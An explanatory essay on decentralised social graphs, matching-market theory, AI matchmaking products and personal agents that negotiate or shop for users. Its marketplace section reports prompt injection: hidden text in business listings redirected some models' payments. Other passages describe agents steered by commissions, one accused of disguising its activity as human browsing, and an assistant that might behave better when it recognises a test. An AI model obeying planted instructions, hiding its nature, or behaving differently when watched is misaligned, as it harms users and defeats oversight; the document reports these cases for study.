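| Bob's contact Alice | 5 | 24 | 16 |
| Bob's contact Priya | 7 | 40 | 83 |
| Bob's contact Omar | 11 | 18 | 48 |
| Carol's contact Alice | 5 | 52 | 16 |
| Carol's contact Kofi | 8 | 89 | 90 |
| Carol's contact Lucy | 13 | 45 | 23 |

Bob and Carol exchange the numbers they have scrambled once, and each scrambles the other's list. The order does not matter, because raising a number to the power of 3 and then 7 gives the same result as 7 and then 3. A shared contact therefore ends up with the same number on both lists. Carol returns Bob's numbers in the order he sent them, so he can see that the match is Alice. He learns only how many other contacts Carol has. Anyone could guess the secrets in this small example, but real systems use numbers so large that guessing is impractical.

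Bob could still cheat by adding people he does not know to his list. If he added Carol's former husband, he could find out whether she still had the man's number. The system could prevent this by requiring a signed credential for every contact. But if Alice has a different identifier in each relationship, comparing Bob's list with Carol's will not show her as a shared contact. They need an identifier for her that both recognise, which weakens the privacy that separate identifiers were meant to provide.

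Two people can use similar techniques to learn that they like each other while keeping one-sided interest secret, but the techniques do not determine which people should compare answers. A city with 25,000 single women and 25,000 single men has 625 million possible couples, most of which have no friend in common.

### How much do strangers have to tell each other?

*A Stable Marriage Requires Communication* (Gonczarowski, Nisan and colleagues, 2014) studies how many yes-or-no questions a system must ask to find a stable matching. In the worst case, the total grows at least with the square of the number of people on each side. At that minimum rate, doubling a city's population quadruples the total number of questions and doubles the number each person has to answer.

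The result still holds if the system only has to find a matching that shares most of its couples with a stable one. It also holds if the system can make random choices, or if all the women can pool their preferences for free and all the men can do the same. Even telling whether a proposed matching is stable or far from stable can take this many questions. Gale and Shapley's procedure is close to the theoretical minimum.

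This limit applies to a company with one central server as much as to a network of phones. A dating app works around it by predicting people's answers from millions of recorded swipes. That pooled record is the company's main advantage, because a decentralised system could make the same predictions only if users published their swipes or trusted someone to collect them.

The worst case may also be unusual. If everyone's preferences are random, Gale and Shapley's procedure needs only about ten proposals from each man in a city with 25,000 men and 25,000 women. But each man must still know which woman to propose to next.

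Some markets reduce the number of conversations by letting people send a few signals of special interest. *From signaling to interviews in random matching markets* (Allman, Ashlagi and colleagues, 2025) reports that applicants for hospital training in the United States can send 5 signals in family medicine and 30 in orthopaedic surgery. It cites a survey of applicants in ear, nose and throat surgery, who could send 25 signals and got about 84 per cent of their interview offers from programmes they had signalled. Applicants may have signalled the programmes most likely to want them anyway, so the signals did not necessarily cause all those offers.

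Allman and colleagues test whether two people who never met would rather have each other than their partners. In their model, people on one side signal their favourites, meet them, and then match with someone they have met. The result depends on which side signals. Suppose 150 applicants want 100 jobs, and each applicant signals five favourites. At least 50 applicants will end up without a job and would accept almost any of the jobs they did not signal. Some employers would rather have one of them than the person they hired. If employers signal instead, most of them hire one of their favourites and have little reason to want a stranger.

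When the smaller side sends the signals, a small number per person can be enough to make the matching almost stable. To make it completely stable, the number of signals per person has to grow roughly with the square of the logarithm of the number of people. Doubling the number of people from 25,000 to 50,000 then means each person needs about 14 per cent more signals.

Even fewer meetings may be enough if someone coordinates them. *Efficient Interview Scheduling for Stable Matching* (Babaioff, Gil and Romm, 2026) finds that applicants need only about two interviews each, on average, when all the options look equally good beforehand. In the model, half of all interviews go better than expected, so an applicant needs two on average to find a job that beats expectations, and after that no untested job looks more attractive. But the algorithm chooses each interview after learning how the earlier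 ones went, so someone has to collect everyone's verdicts. *Stable Matching with Interviews* (2025) also finds that each person needs relatively few interviews in markets where people fall into known tiers.

These results reduce the number of meetings people need, but not the work of finding candidates. To signal her five favourites among 25,000 men, a woman has to know who they are, so someone must index the profiles and rank them for her. In the AT Protocol, an App View and a feed operator could do this. They would do much the same job as a dating company, but she could replace either of them without starting again.

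### What people use now

Anyone can copy Bluesky's relationship graph. Bluesky grew from just under 26 million accounts to over 41 million during 2025, according to heise's *Bluesky*. On 2 December 2026, it had 48.0 million accounts and 4.04 billion follows, or about 84 follows per account, according to bskycheck's *Bluesky User Count (Live) & Stats*.

Far fewer people use Bluesky regularly. bskycheck's *Bluesky this week* (2026) counted 2.74 million active accounts between 9 and 15 November. Daring Fireball's *Bluesky's Active User Base Is Shrinking, and Remains Tiny Compared to Threads* (2026) cites an estimate by the analytics company Similarweb that 10.4 million people used the mobile app in June 2026, 27 per cent fewer than a year earlier. The monthly figure covers a longer period and may include people who read without posting. Daring Fireball warns that outside estimates of app use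 are unreliable, but both sources suggest that most accounts are inactive.

Relationship credentials have had only a small trial. In February 2026, 200 people at a conference in California tried an app from the software company Affinidi that let them exchange credentials and encrypted messages. They made more than 650 connections in a day, or about 6.5 per person, according to LF Decentralized Trust's *Decentralized Trust Infrastructure at LF*. The conference was about digital identity, so the trial is weak evidence of whether other people would bother. Harvard's Applied Social Media Lab also demonstrated a prototype wallet for the credentials that week, as described in its *asml presents at the linux foundation summit week* (2026).

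The first regular users may be the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. New developers must already get two existing developers to sign their cryptographic keys, but this web of signatures is public, and volunteers and staff maintain it by hand. Its weaknesses became more worrying after an attacker spent two years gaining control of a widely used Linux utility under a false identity. *Cryptographic Proofs of Personhood* (Reed, Gore and Montgomery, 2026), an October conference talk, proposed replacing the web with First Person credentials and described the software as ready to adopt. Affinidi, which helped build the software, has described the kernel project as "still being explored".

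| Part of the system | Stage reached |
|---|---|
| Public follows and user-chosen feeds on the AT Protocol | In everyday use |
| Moving an AT Protocol account to another host | In use, but by few people |
| Non-public data on the AT Protocol | Test version in August 2026, with a launch planned for later that year |
| Exchanging relationship credentials | One-day trial with 200 people |
| Relationship credentials for Linux kernel developers | Proposed and demonstrated |
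| Common standards for relationship credentials | In draft |
| Stable matching of strangers through signals without a central coordinator | Mathematical models |

### Would there be enough people to meet?

Suppose a woman would get on well with one in a hundred of the 25,000 single men in her city. There are 250 such men, but if only 2 per cent of the city's singles join a new service, she can expect to find five of them there.

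Supporters of shared protocols reply that a new app does not have to start from nothing, because people can use their existing accounts and connections. In that November week, bskycheck counted 146 apps besides Bluesky in use on the AT Protocol. One service, Sifa, offers a professional profile as an alternative to LinkedIn.

This makes it easier for people to try a new app, but it does not mean they will. Bluesky's users joined to read and write posts, and they live all over the world. A dating app on the AT Protocol would still need enough single people in one city to create dating profiles. A shared graph would help most with introductions through friends, since the app could immediately look up who knows whom.

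### Does it matter if almost everyone stays put?

People rarely change a default, and nearly all Bluesky users have stayed on the company's own servers. In September 2026, those servers hosted about 69.5 million identities, according to Sifa's *atproto stats for nerds*. Blacksky, the largest independent host, had 42,000, and Eurosky, a European non-profit, had 31,500. These figures include bots and abandoned accounts. New users are slightly more likely to use an independent host. Of the 138,076 accounts created in the week of 9 to 15 November, 4,357, or about 3 per cent, were on independent hosts.

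The default host also has considerable power over its users. Bluesky's servers hold users' signing keys, because the developers feared most people would lose the keys or have them stolen. A dishonest host could therefore sign a follow that Lena never made. In 2024, Bluesky ran the main directory that links identifiers to hosts, although it planned to hand the directory over to a group of independent organisations.

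But people benefit from being able to leave even if they never do. By mid-2025, people could use Bluesky without relying on any of the company's infrastructure, and a few were doing so, according to *Bluesky Report*. Blacksky runs its own relay, data server, moderation services and app, according to Plurality. If Bluesky began to treat its users badly, they could go elsewhere and keep their followers.

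That threat restrains the company only if users would notice bad treatment and other hosts could take them in. A host with 42,000 accounts could not easily accept ten million more in a week. Hosting a few accounts is cheap, but an independent group would have to find a way to pay for indexing the whole network, which is expensive.

### A relationship belongs to two people

When Lena shares her contacts, she also shares information about people who may not want her to. Facebook once let outside apps collect data about their users' friends. About 270,000 people installed one such app, a personality quiz, and Facebook later estimated that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica might have obtained data on up to 87 million people, or more than 300 for each person who installed the quiz. A right to take one's social graph elsewhere could make such leaks easier.

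The First Person design requires both people to sign. The AT Protocol treats a follow as the follower's own statement, so Lena can follow Omar without his consent, though he can block her. Utah's amended law will require consent from the other people in someone's graph.

Consent protects people, but it leaves gaps in the graph. Suppose people agree to include 30 per cent of their relationships, chosen independently. An introduction through a friend depends on two relationships, so only 9 per cent of the possible introductions would remain. A company that already holds the whole graph does not have these gaps.

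Signing a credential also doesn't give Alice control over what Bob does with it. He could show it to her employer, for instance. She could set an early expiry date or revoke the credential, but the employer would still know what it had seen. A fairer rule might let each of them keep a private record of the relationship but require both to agree before anyone publishes it. Software could enforce this within an app, but outside it Alice would have to rely on the law or Bob's goodwill. The group writing the standards has set up a task force on such harms, according to Trust Over IP's *Decentralized Trust Graph Working Group*.

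### Fake accounts and dangerous people

Sifa estimates that 43.5 million identities on the AT Protocol, or 38 per cent of those it counted, are on hosts used for mass registrations and other junk. On a dating service, fake accounts would waste people's time and also undermine signals. *Optimal Signaling Mechanisms for One-round Matching Markets* (2026) points out that signals are valuable because they are scarce, and mentions a dating site that gave its users virtual roses to send. If each account can send five roses, Bob can open ten accounts and send fifty, which makes each rose mean less.

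A company can limit this by checking phone numbers and watching for suspicious behaviour across its whole service. The First Person design relies instead on personhood credentials, which a trusted organisation issues to each person only once. In *A Cryptographic Framework for Proof of Personhood*, Choudhuri, Garg and colleagues (2026) show how to combine these with relationship credentials so that someone can prove they are a unique person without revealing who they are. Users still have to trust the organisations that issue personhood credentials, because a careless or corrupt one could give Bob ten of them.

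Even a reliable credential would show only that Bob is real, not that he is safe to meet. A dating company can ban a man after several women report him, but on a network of independent apps, he could move to one with no record of the complaints. The AT Protocol lets independent services attach warning labels to accounts that other apps can apply. Shared warnings would make it harder for a dangerous man to start again on another app, but a false accusation could also follow someone from app to app.

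Blocking raises a similar problem. If Lena blocks a man who is harassing her, every App View needs a record of the block so that it can hide his replies. Blocks on the AT Protocol are therefore public, and the man, or anyone else, can see that she has blocked him. On a centralised service, only the company needs a list of who has blocked whom.

### Who decides what the ranking is for?

People can hold all their own data and still not know what a ranking is meant to achieve. The AT Protocol lets feed operators choose posts however they like. The operator of Lena's bird feed could start accepting money to promote certain photos, or use her likes to work out what keeps her scrolling. Unless the operator published its method, someone else would still be optimising her feed for a purpose she couldn't see, even though she had chosen the operator.

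She could change feeds in a minute and keep all her connections. A new feed can also draw on everyone's public posts from its first day, so operators can compete on the quality of their ranking. People had made tens of thousands of feeds by early 2024.

Competition would work less well for dating feeds, because users cannot quickly judge whether the suggestions are good. Lena's choice of feed would also not affect where she appears in Omar's.

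If everyone picks the ranking that suits them best, they may also end up competing for the same people. Planning all the lists together could produce more matches, as it did in the simulated dating market. But people who had chosen their own feeds would have to agree on a common plan and on who runs it.

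## If a personal AI agent does the matching, whom does it serve?

People use "AI matchmaking" to mean two things. A dating company can use an AI model to pick partners for its customers, in which case the company still sets the objective. Or a person can use a personal agent, software that searches and negotiates on their behalf and could deal with many companies at once. *A Reddit user gave an AI agent 6 months and $50,000* (Caswell, 2026) describes a man who asked Anthropic's Claude to find him a wife. Dating companies already sell AI matchmakers, but personal agents that introduce people exist mainly as proposals and experiments.

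### The AI matchmakers on sale

Dating apps' worldwide revenue fell in 2025 for the first time, according to Marketplace's *How dating apps hope to win users back* (2026), and the companies hope AI will bring back people who are tired of swiping. Tinder's main effort is Chemistry, which reached the United States and Canada in March 2026 after tests in Australia and New Zealand (IBTimes UK's *Tinder's Answer to Dating App Burnout* (2026)). Chemistry asks users questions and, if they agree, analyses the photos on their phones for signs of their interests and personality. It combines the results with their profiles and stated preferences to suggest a few people each day. Global Dating Insights reports that the photo analysis runs on the phone and that Tinder uploads only selected photos and deletes unused insights within 90 days.

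The AI features that Hinge and Bumble promote mostly help people present themselves. Hinge suggests conversation starters and comments on profile answers, and Bumble helps users build their profiles. Hinge's founder, Justin McLeod, told Fortune (2025) that he wanted to limit AI to coaching, though he expected it to streamline matching later. He has since left Hinge to start Overtone, which plans to introduce people through voice conversations, without profiles or feeds. By August 2026, Overtone had raised $18 million, some of it from Hinge's owner, Match Group, but had not launched and had disclosed little about how it would choose matches (Fullerton (2026), in *Dating Appdates (Aug '26)*).

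Another new service, Known, interviews users by voice about their upbringing, personality and past relationships. The interview lasts 30 minutes, according to Song's *AI Dating App* (2026), though one user in San Francisco finished in about 15. Weeks later she got a single match, with a written summary of why the two might be compatible. The match was not her type, and she did not want to pay the $15 Known charged to meet, according to South China Morning Post's *No more swiping?* (2026). Ditto also has no swiping and tells users whom to date, according to Charlie's *THE NEWEST DATING APP DOESN'T LET YOU SWIPE* (2026).

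A service that presents one person at a time reveals even less about its objective than a feed does. Someone who swipes through thirty profiles gets at least a rough idea of who is available, but a Known user sees one stranger and cannot tell whether the software passed over someone better. The written summary explains why the two might get on, but not why the software chose this person over the others. A language model could write a persuasive summary for almost any couple.

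The summary may also affect the date. Poorly matched pairs had more conversations when OkCupid told them they were well matched. Known could find out how much its choices matter by pairing some consenting users at random, giving them equally warm summaries, and comparing how the dates went.

### What they charge for, and what they report

The new services charge in different ways. Grindr's Edge, which assesses compatibility and recommends dates, costs $120 a month. Keeper, a matchmaking start-up, offers one match at a time and charges a five-figure fee only if the match works, according to VICE's *New AI Matchmaker, Keeper, Will Find Your Soulmate (For a Hefty Price)*. The table is for a hypothetical client who wants a lasting partner, meets one person a month and pays Keeper $20,000.

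| Service | Income if the first introduction succeeds | Income if the tenth succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Known, at $15 a meeting | $15 | $150 |
| Grindr's Edge, at $120 a month | $120 | $1,200 |
| Keeper, at $20,000 for a success | $20,000 | $20,000 |

Keeper has no reason to delay a match, because it charges a kind of price that Gieselmann's platform could not charge. But it has a reason to favour clients who are rich and easy to match, and it may argue with them about what counts as a success. Known earns more from ten disappointing dates than from one good one, although a reputation for bad dates would seriously harm a new company with few users.

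The companies have published little about results. In late 2025, Match Group said that Sparks, its measure of longer conversations, had risen among Tinder's youngest users while the number of paying users fell (StockStory's *Match Group's Q3 Earnings Call* (2025)). Chemistry was still in limited testing then, so it is unlikely to explain a rise across the whole app.

Tokyo's city government runs its own AI matchmaking service and counts marriages. *Tokyo lets AI play matchmaker* (Mehrotra, 2026) reports 265 since 2024, and Fullerton put the figure at 285 a few weeks later. Marriages are much closer than Sparks to what many users want, but the totals do not show how many of these people would have married someone anyway. The city also wants to raise the birth rate. Its users at least know this, but someone who wants a partner and no children might wonder whether the city's software is meant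 to help them.

### A registry of wishes

*Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026), by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes a tool that would connect people who should know each other, perhaps before they think of looking. Forethought calls this a "magic network" or "background networking". The tool would match business partners, campaigners and neighbours as well as couples.

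A user first gives an agent access to sources such as social media posts, emails and chatbot conversations. An AI model summarises these in a private profile of what the user wants and can offer. The agent may then interview the user about the least certain parts of the profile, and the user can add wishes directly. A searchable registry organises the wishes of everyone who has joined. Each user's agent searches it in the background and sees only enough about a possible match to judge whether it is worth pursuing. If it is, the agent notifies its user or takes the first steps towards an introduction.

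Suppose Dana wants to open a community workshop but has no tools, and Yusuf, a retired joiner two streets away, has a garage full of them. Neither is looking for the other. Dana's helper finds in the registry that someone nearby has woodworking equipment and free evenings, and Yusuf's finds that someone nearby wants to start a workshop. Each helper asks its user whether they want an introduction, and if both say yes, the helpers exchange names. A dating app could not have introduced them, because Yusuf would have had no reason to join one.

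Forethought thinks current AI could run a basic version, but is unsure how to handle privacy. If too many people can see the wishes in the registry, companies, governments or stalkers could use them to exploit or harass people. If nobody else can see them, criminals could use the registry to find accomplices, and companies could use similar tools to collude against the public. Forethought suggests a filter that decides who can see which data, but doesn't claim it would be enough.

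Limited disclosure is also hard to maintain when someone can search repeatedly. A hospital manager might ask how many people in the registry are nurses and learn there are 150. Adding the name of a village reduces the number to three, and adding "wants to leave their job" reduces it to one. None of these answers names anyone, but the manager can now probably guess who wants to leave. The registry could refuse to answer when a group is very small, but it would then miss many of the unusual matches that make it worthwhile.

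Somebody also has to pay for the registry. Forethought expects that people would pay to discover opportunities, much as they pay brokers. If the registry earned a fee for each completed deal, its operator would have the same incentive as a broker to complete deals, including ones its users would be better off refusing.

### A hundred customers order dinner

Researchers have begun to test how AI agents deal with each other. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) simulates a market in which assistant agents represent customers and service agents represent businesses. The larger version has 100 customers, each with particular requirements, and 300 businesses, which are Mexican restaurants in one set of tests and building contractors in another. The assistants can search, ask questions and pay, and the service agents can answer and make offers.

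A customer's gain from a purchase is

gain = value × fit − price

where fit is 1 if the business meets every requirement and 0 if it misses any. The researchers set the value at twice the average price of what the customer wants. If a customer wants a dish that costs $12 on average, in a restaurant with live music, the value is $24.

| Restaurant | Live music? | Price | Customer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
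| A | Yes | $13 | $11 |
| B | Yes | $10 | $14 |
| C | No | $9 | −$9 |

An assistant that goes by price alone chooses C and wastes the customer's money. To find B, it has to ask about the music and compare the offers.

The better models chose well when the search tool gave them the three most suitable businesses. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the greatest possible total gain for customers. With an ordinary keyword search, the leading models did worse, but still did better than always choosing the cheapest business with the right items on its menu.

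When the researchers raised the number of search results from 3 to 100, customers' total gain fell by 4 per cent with GPT-4o, 44 per cent with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting and 65 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many the search returned. This is a serious weakness, because a large part of an agent's appeal is its ability to look through thousands of options.

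The assistants also tended to accept the first offer they received, choosing it 60 to 100 per cent of the time, depending on the model and the market. They rarely chose the third. Bansal and colleagues estimated that replying first typically gave a 10- to 30-fold advantage. If C's agent replies first, the customer may never hear from B. Businesses in such a market would have more reason to speed up their replies than to improve their food.

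Some businesses in the simulation tried to cheat with fake awards, invented reviews, warnings that their rivals would cause food poisoning, or hidden text disguised as an instruction to the assistant. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these tricks, but GPT-4o and two smaller open models did not, and the hidden instructions often redirected all of their payments to the dishonest business.

These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may compare offers more carefully. But the experiment tested only competence, not loyalty. Every assistant had instructions to get the best result for its customer, so the losses came from mistakes. The restaurants would also serve anyone who paid. A person or an employer may refuse, so a dating agent could choose perfectly for its user and still be turned down.

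### The person with the better agent

In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude agents spent a week buying and selling real belongings on behalf of employees in the company's San Francisco office. According to VPNCentral's *Claude AI Agents Closed 186 Deals in Anthropic Marketplace Experiment*, 69 employees took part, and their agents completed 186 deals worth just over $4,000, or about $22 per deal.

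Some agents ran on Claude Opus 4.5, a stronger model, and others on the cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5. Opus agents got $2.68 more for each item they sold and paid $2.45 less for each item they bought, differences of roughly 12 per cent of the average price. The employees did not clearly notice when they had the weaker agent. The experiment was small and took place among colleagues, but if the pattern holds elsewhere, people who can afford better agents will gain at the expense of people who cannot, and those with weaker agents may think they got a fair deal.

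Later research has mostly added reasons for caution. *When Agents Shop for You* (2026) cites work in which shopping agents overspent and agreed to unreasonable purchases. The paper itself studies agents that get only a verbal description of the customer and no explicit spending limit, which is closer to the way many people would use them. *From Chats to Markets* (2026), which introduces a test of negotiating agents, found that current models resist obvious attempts to exploit a contract. It also warns that large numbers of negotiating agents could worsen collusion and price discrimination.

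Even a market of loyal and capable agents would need a way to settle competing claims. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) notes that technical standards now let an agent reach a service, pay for something and prove its identity, but that none determines who gets something when many agents want it. If a thousand agents correctly conclude that the same flat is ideal for their users, only one user can have it and the rest will have to look elsewhere. Gale and Shapley's procedure settles such claims for doctors and hospitals, but only because everyone agrees to use it.

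### Could cheap agents weaken the platforms?

In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) argue that AI agents could transform markets by making it much cheaper to search, communicate and make contracts. The title refers to the economist Ronald Coase, who argued in 1937 that such costs shape how firms and markets are organised. MIT IDE, a research centre on the digital economy, gives the example of someone who finds a flat with an AI agent instead of a human broker.

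Much of a large platform's power comes from the effort it takes to use several platforms at once. Suppose a woman would get on well with 250 men in her city, and they are spread over five dating apps. If 150 of them are on the largest app, she will probably join that one and ignore the rest. An agent with access to all five could search all 250 profiles for her. A new app with only five suitable men would also be worth including, since checking it would take her no effort. New services could then compete without first persuading large numbers of users to switch.

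Agents could also make clearing houses more practical. Shahidi and colleagues say that making it easier to find out what people want would expand the range of possible market designs. An agent could try to rank 25,000 strangers, which no person can do. If assessing each of the 625 million possible couples in a city of 50,000 single people costs a hundredth of a cent, assessing them all costs $62,500, or $1.25 a person. A central procedure could then use the rankings to compute a stable matching.

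The rankings would still be guesses, since even long questionnaires could not predict which speed daters would particularly want each other. An agent that has read years of someone's messages has more information, but no one has shown that it can make this prediction. If it cannot, the procedure will match people using the wrong preferences, and the result may not be stable under their real ones.

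Shahidi and colleagues regard whether agents will make people better off overall as a question for future evidence. They also expect new problems, including congestion and prices that are harder to compare. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Will there be a Coasean singularity?*, they say much depends on whether agents work within one platform or across several.

### Floods and blockades

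When agents make it easier to contact people, each message becomes weaker evidence of interest and easier to ignore. In a town with 100 single men and 100 single women, where each man writes to five women a week, each woman gets five messages on average, and each is a sign of real interest. If the men's agents write to everyone, each woman gets 100 messages. Her own agent can read them all in a second, but it can't tell from them which men are keen.

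Something similar has happened in hiring. When an online labour market offered employers AI-written drafts of their job posts, employers posted more jobs but made no more matches. If each person could send only five approaches a week, an approach would show real interest again. But someone would have to count each person's approaches across every app and agent, and whoever did that would have some of the power that platforms have now.

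Platforms can also shut agents out. In November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser can shop for a user. It accused Perplexity of entering customers' accounts without Amazon's permission and disguising the software's activity as a person's browsing. Perplexity argued that an agent acting on a customer's instructions should have the same access as the customer.

A shop has a legitimate reason to want to know when software is placing orders, since an agent could buy the wrong thing or fall for a scam. It also has a financial reason to keep agents out. In the earlier example of two kettles, the shop featured the more expensive offer because it earned more from that sale. An agent that compared both would choose the cheaper kettle and would not look at adverts.

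Dating apps have a better argument for blocking agents than shopping sites do, because a person who shows her profile to other members has not agreed to let their software copy it. An app could let agents search only the profiles of people who consent, though this would also let it decide which agents to admit. Data portability laws do not settle whether apps may block agents. Utah's Digital Choice Act, for example, does not require social media companies to let an agent send messages or make purchases.

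### If someone else pays the agent

Companies will build most personal agents and will need to earn money from them. Suppose an assistant finds two equally good flats for a tenant. The first costs $1,500 a month and the second $1,560, but the second flat's landlord pays the assistant's maker a $300 commission. If the assistant recommends only the second and the tenant takes it, the maker earns $300 and she pays $720 more over a year. She would gladly pay $300 to avoid this, but she doesn't know the first flat exists.

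Adverts create the same conflict less directly. On the freelance platform that promoted paying members, employers clicked on more of those members but hired slightly fewer people overall. An assistant could do more harm than a page of adverts, because it may give one answer without showing the alternatives.

If the tenant pays for the assistant herself, its maker has less reason to favour the second landlord. When she finds a partner, she stops needing a dating app, but she may still want a general assistant to book flights and answer emails. A company that sells such an assistant by subscription therefore loses little by helping her find someone quickly. However, it can still collect commissions on top of the subscription.

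A loyal agent is not necessarily the best choice either. Suppose a tenant runs a small free model on her own computer, where no company can take a commission. If it trails a commercial assistant in negotiation by as much as Haiku trailed Opus, she might pay $2.45 more for a second-hand lamp. Even if the commercial assistant steered her to a seller charging $1 more, in return for a commission, she would still save $1.45 by using it. That saving would disappear if its maker began steering her to sellers who charged $2.45 more.

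### What would make an agent answerable

Whether an agent serves its user depends on practical arrangements that she can ask about before she relies on it.

| Question | Weaker arrangement | Stronger arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | Advertisers, or the businesses it recommends | The user, with any other payment banned or disclosed for each recommendation |
| Who can inspect it? | Only its maker | The user, who can see the options it rejected, and independent testers |
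| Who can replace it? | Nobody, without losing everything it has learned | The user, who keeps the profile and can give it to another agent |

A record of what an agent did is more useful than its explanation. The assistant that recommended the $1,560 flat could truthfully say that the flat is bright and close to a station, but a list of every flat it found, with the rent and any commission, would show the tenant what she had missed. Few people would read such lists regularly, but a consumer group could collect them from volunteers, much as researchers did with Uber drivers' records.

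Independent testers could also use simulated markets to measure how loyal an assistant is to its user. Microsoft has published the code for its marketplace, so anyone can run it. Testers could give an assistant the same customers and restaurants twice, and the second time tell it that restaurant A pays the assistant's maker a commission. If it then chose A more often, they would know that the commission had influenced it, and could calculate how much worse off the customers were. This is much easier than auditing a dating app, where fake profiles waste real people's time. An assistant that recognised the test might behave better than usual, so testers would need to check real purchases as well.

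Replacing a personal agent could be harder than leaving a dating app. After three years, an agent may know what its user regrets, whom she avoids and the most she will pay. European law generally does not let her take a company's conclusions about her with her when she leaves, so a new agent would have to learn these things from scratch, and she might put up with a lot of bad advice rather than switch. Keeping the profile in a personal data store would help, especially if the agent wrote it in plain language. She could then correct it, delete anything she wanted to keep private, and give the same copy to two rival agents to see whether they recommended the same flat.
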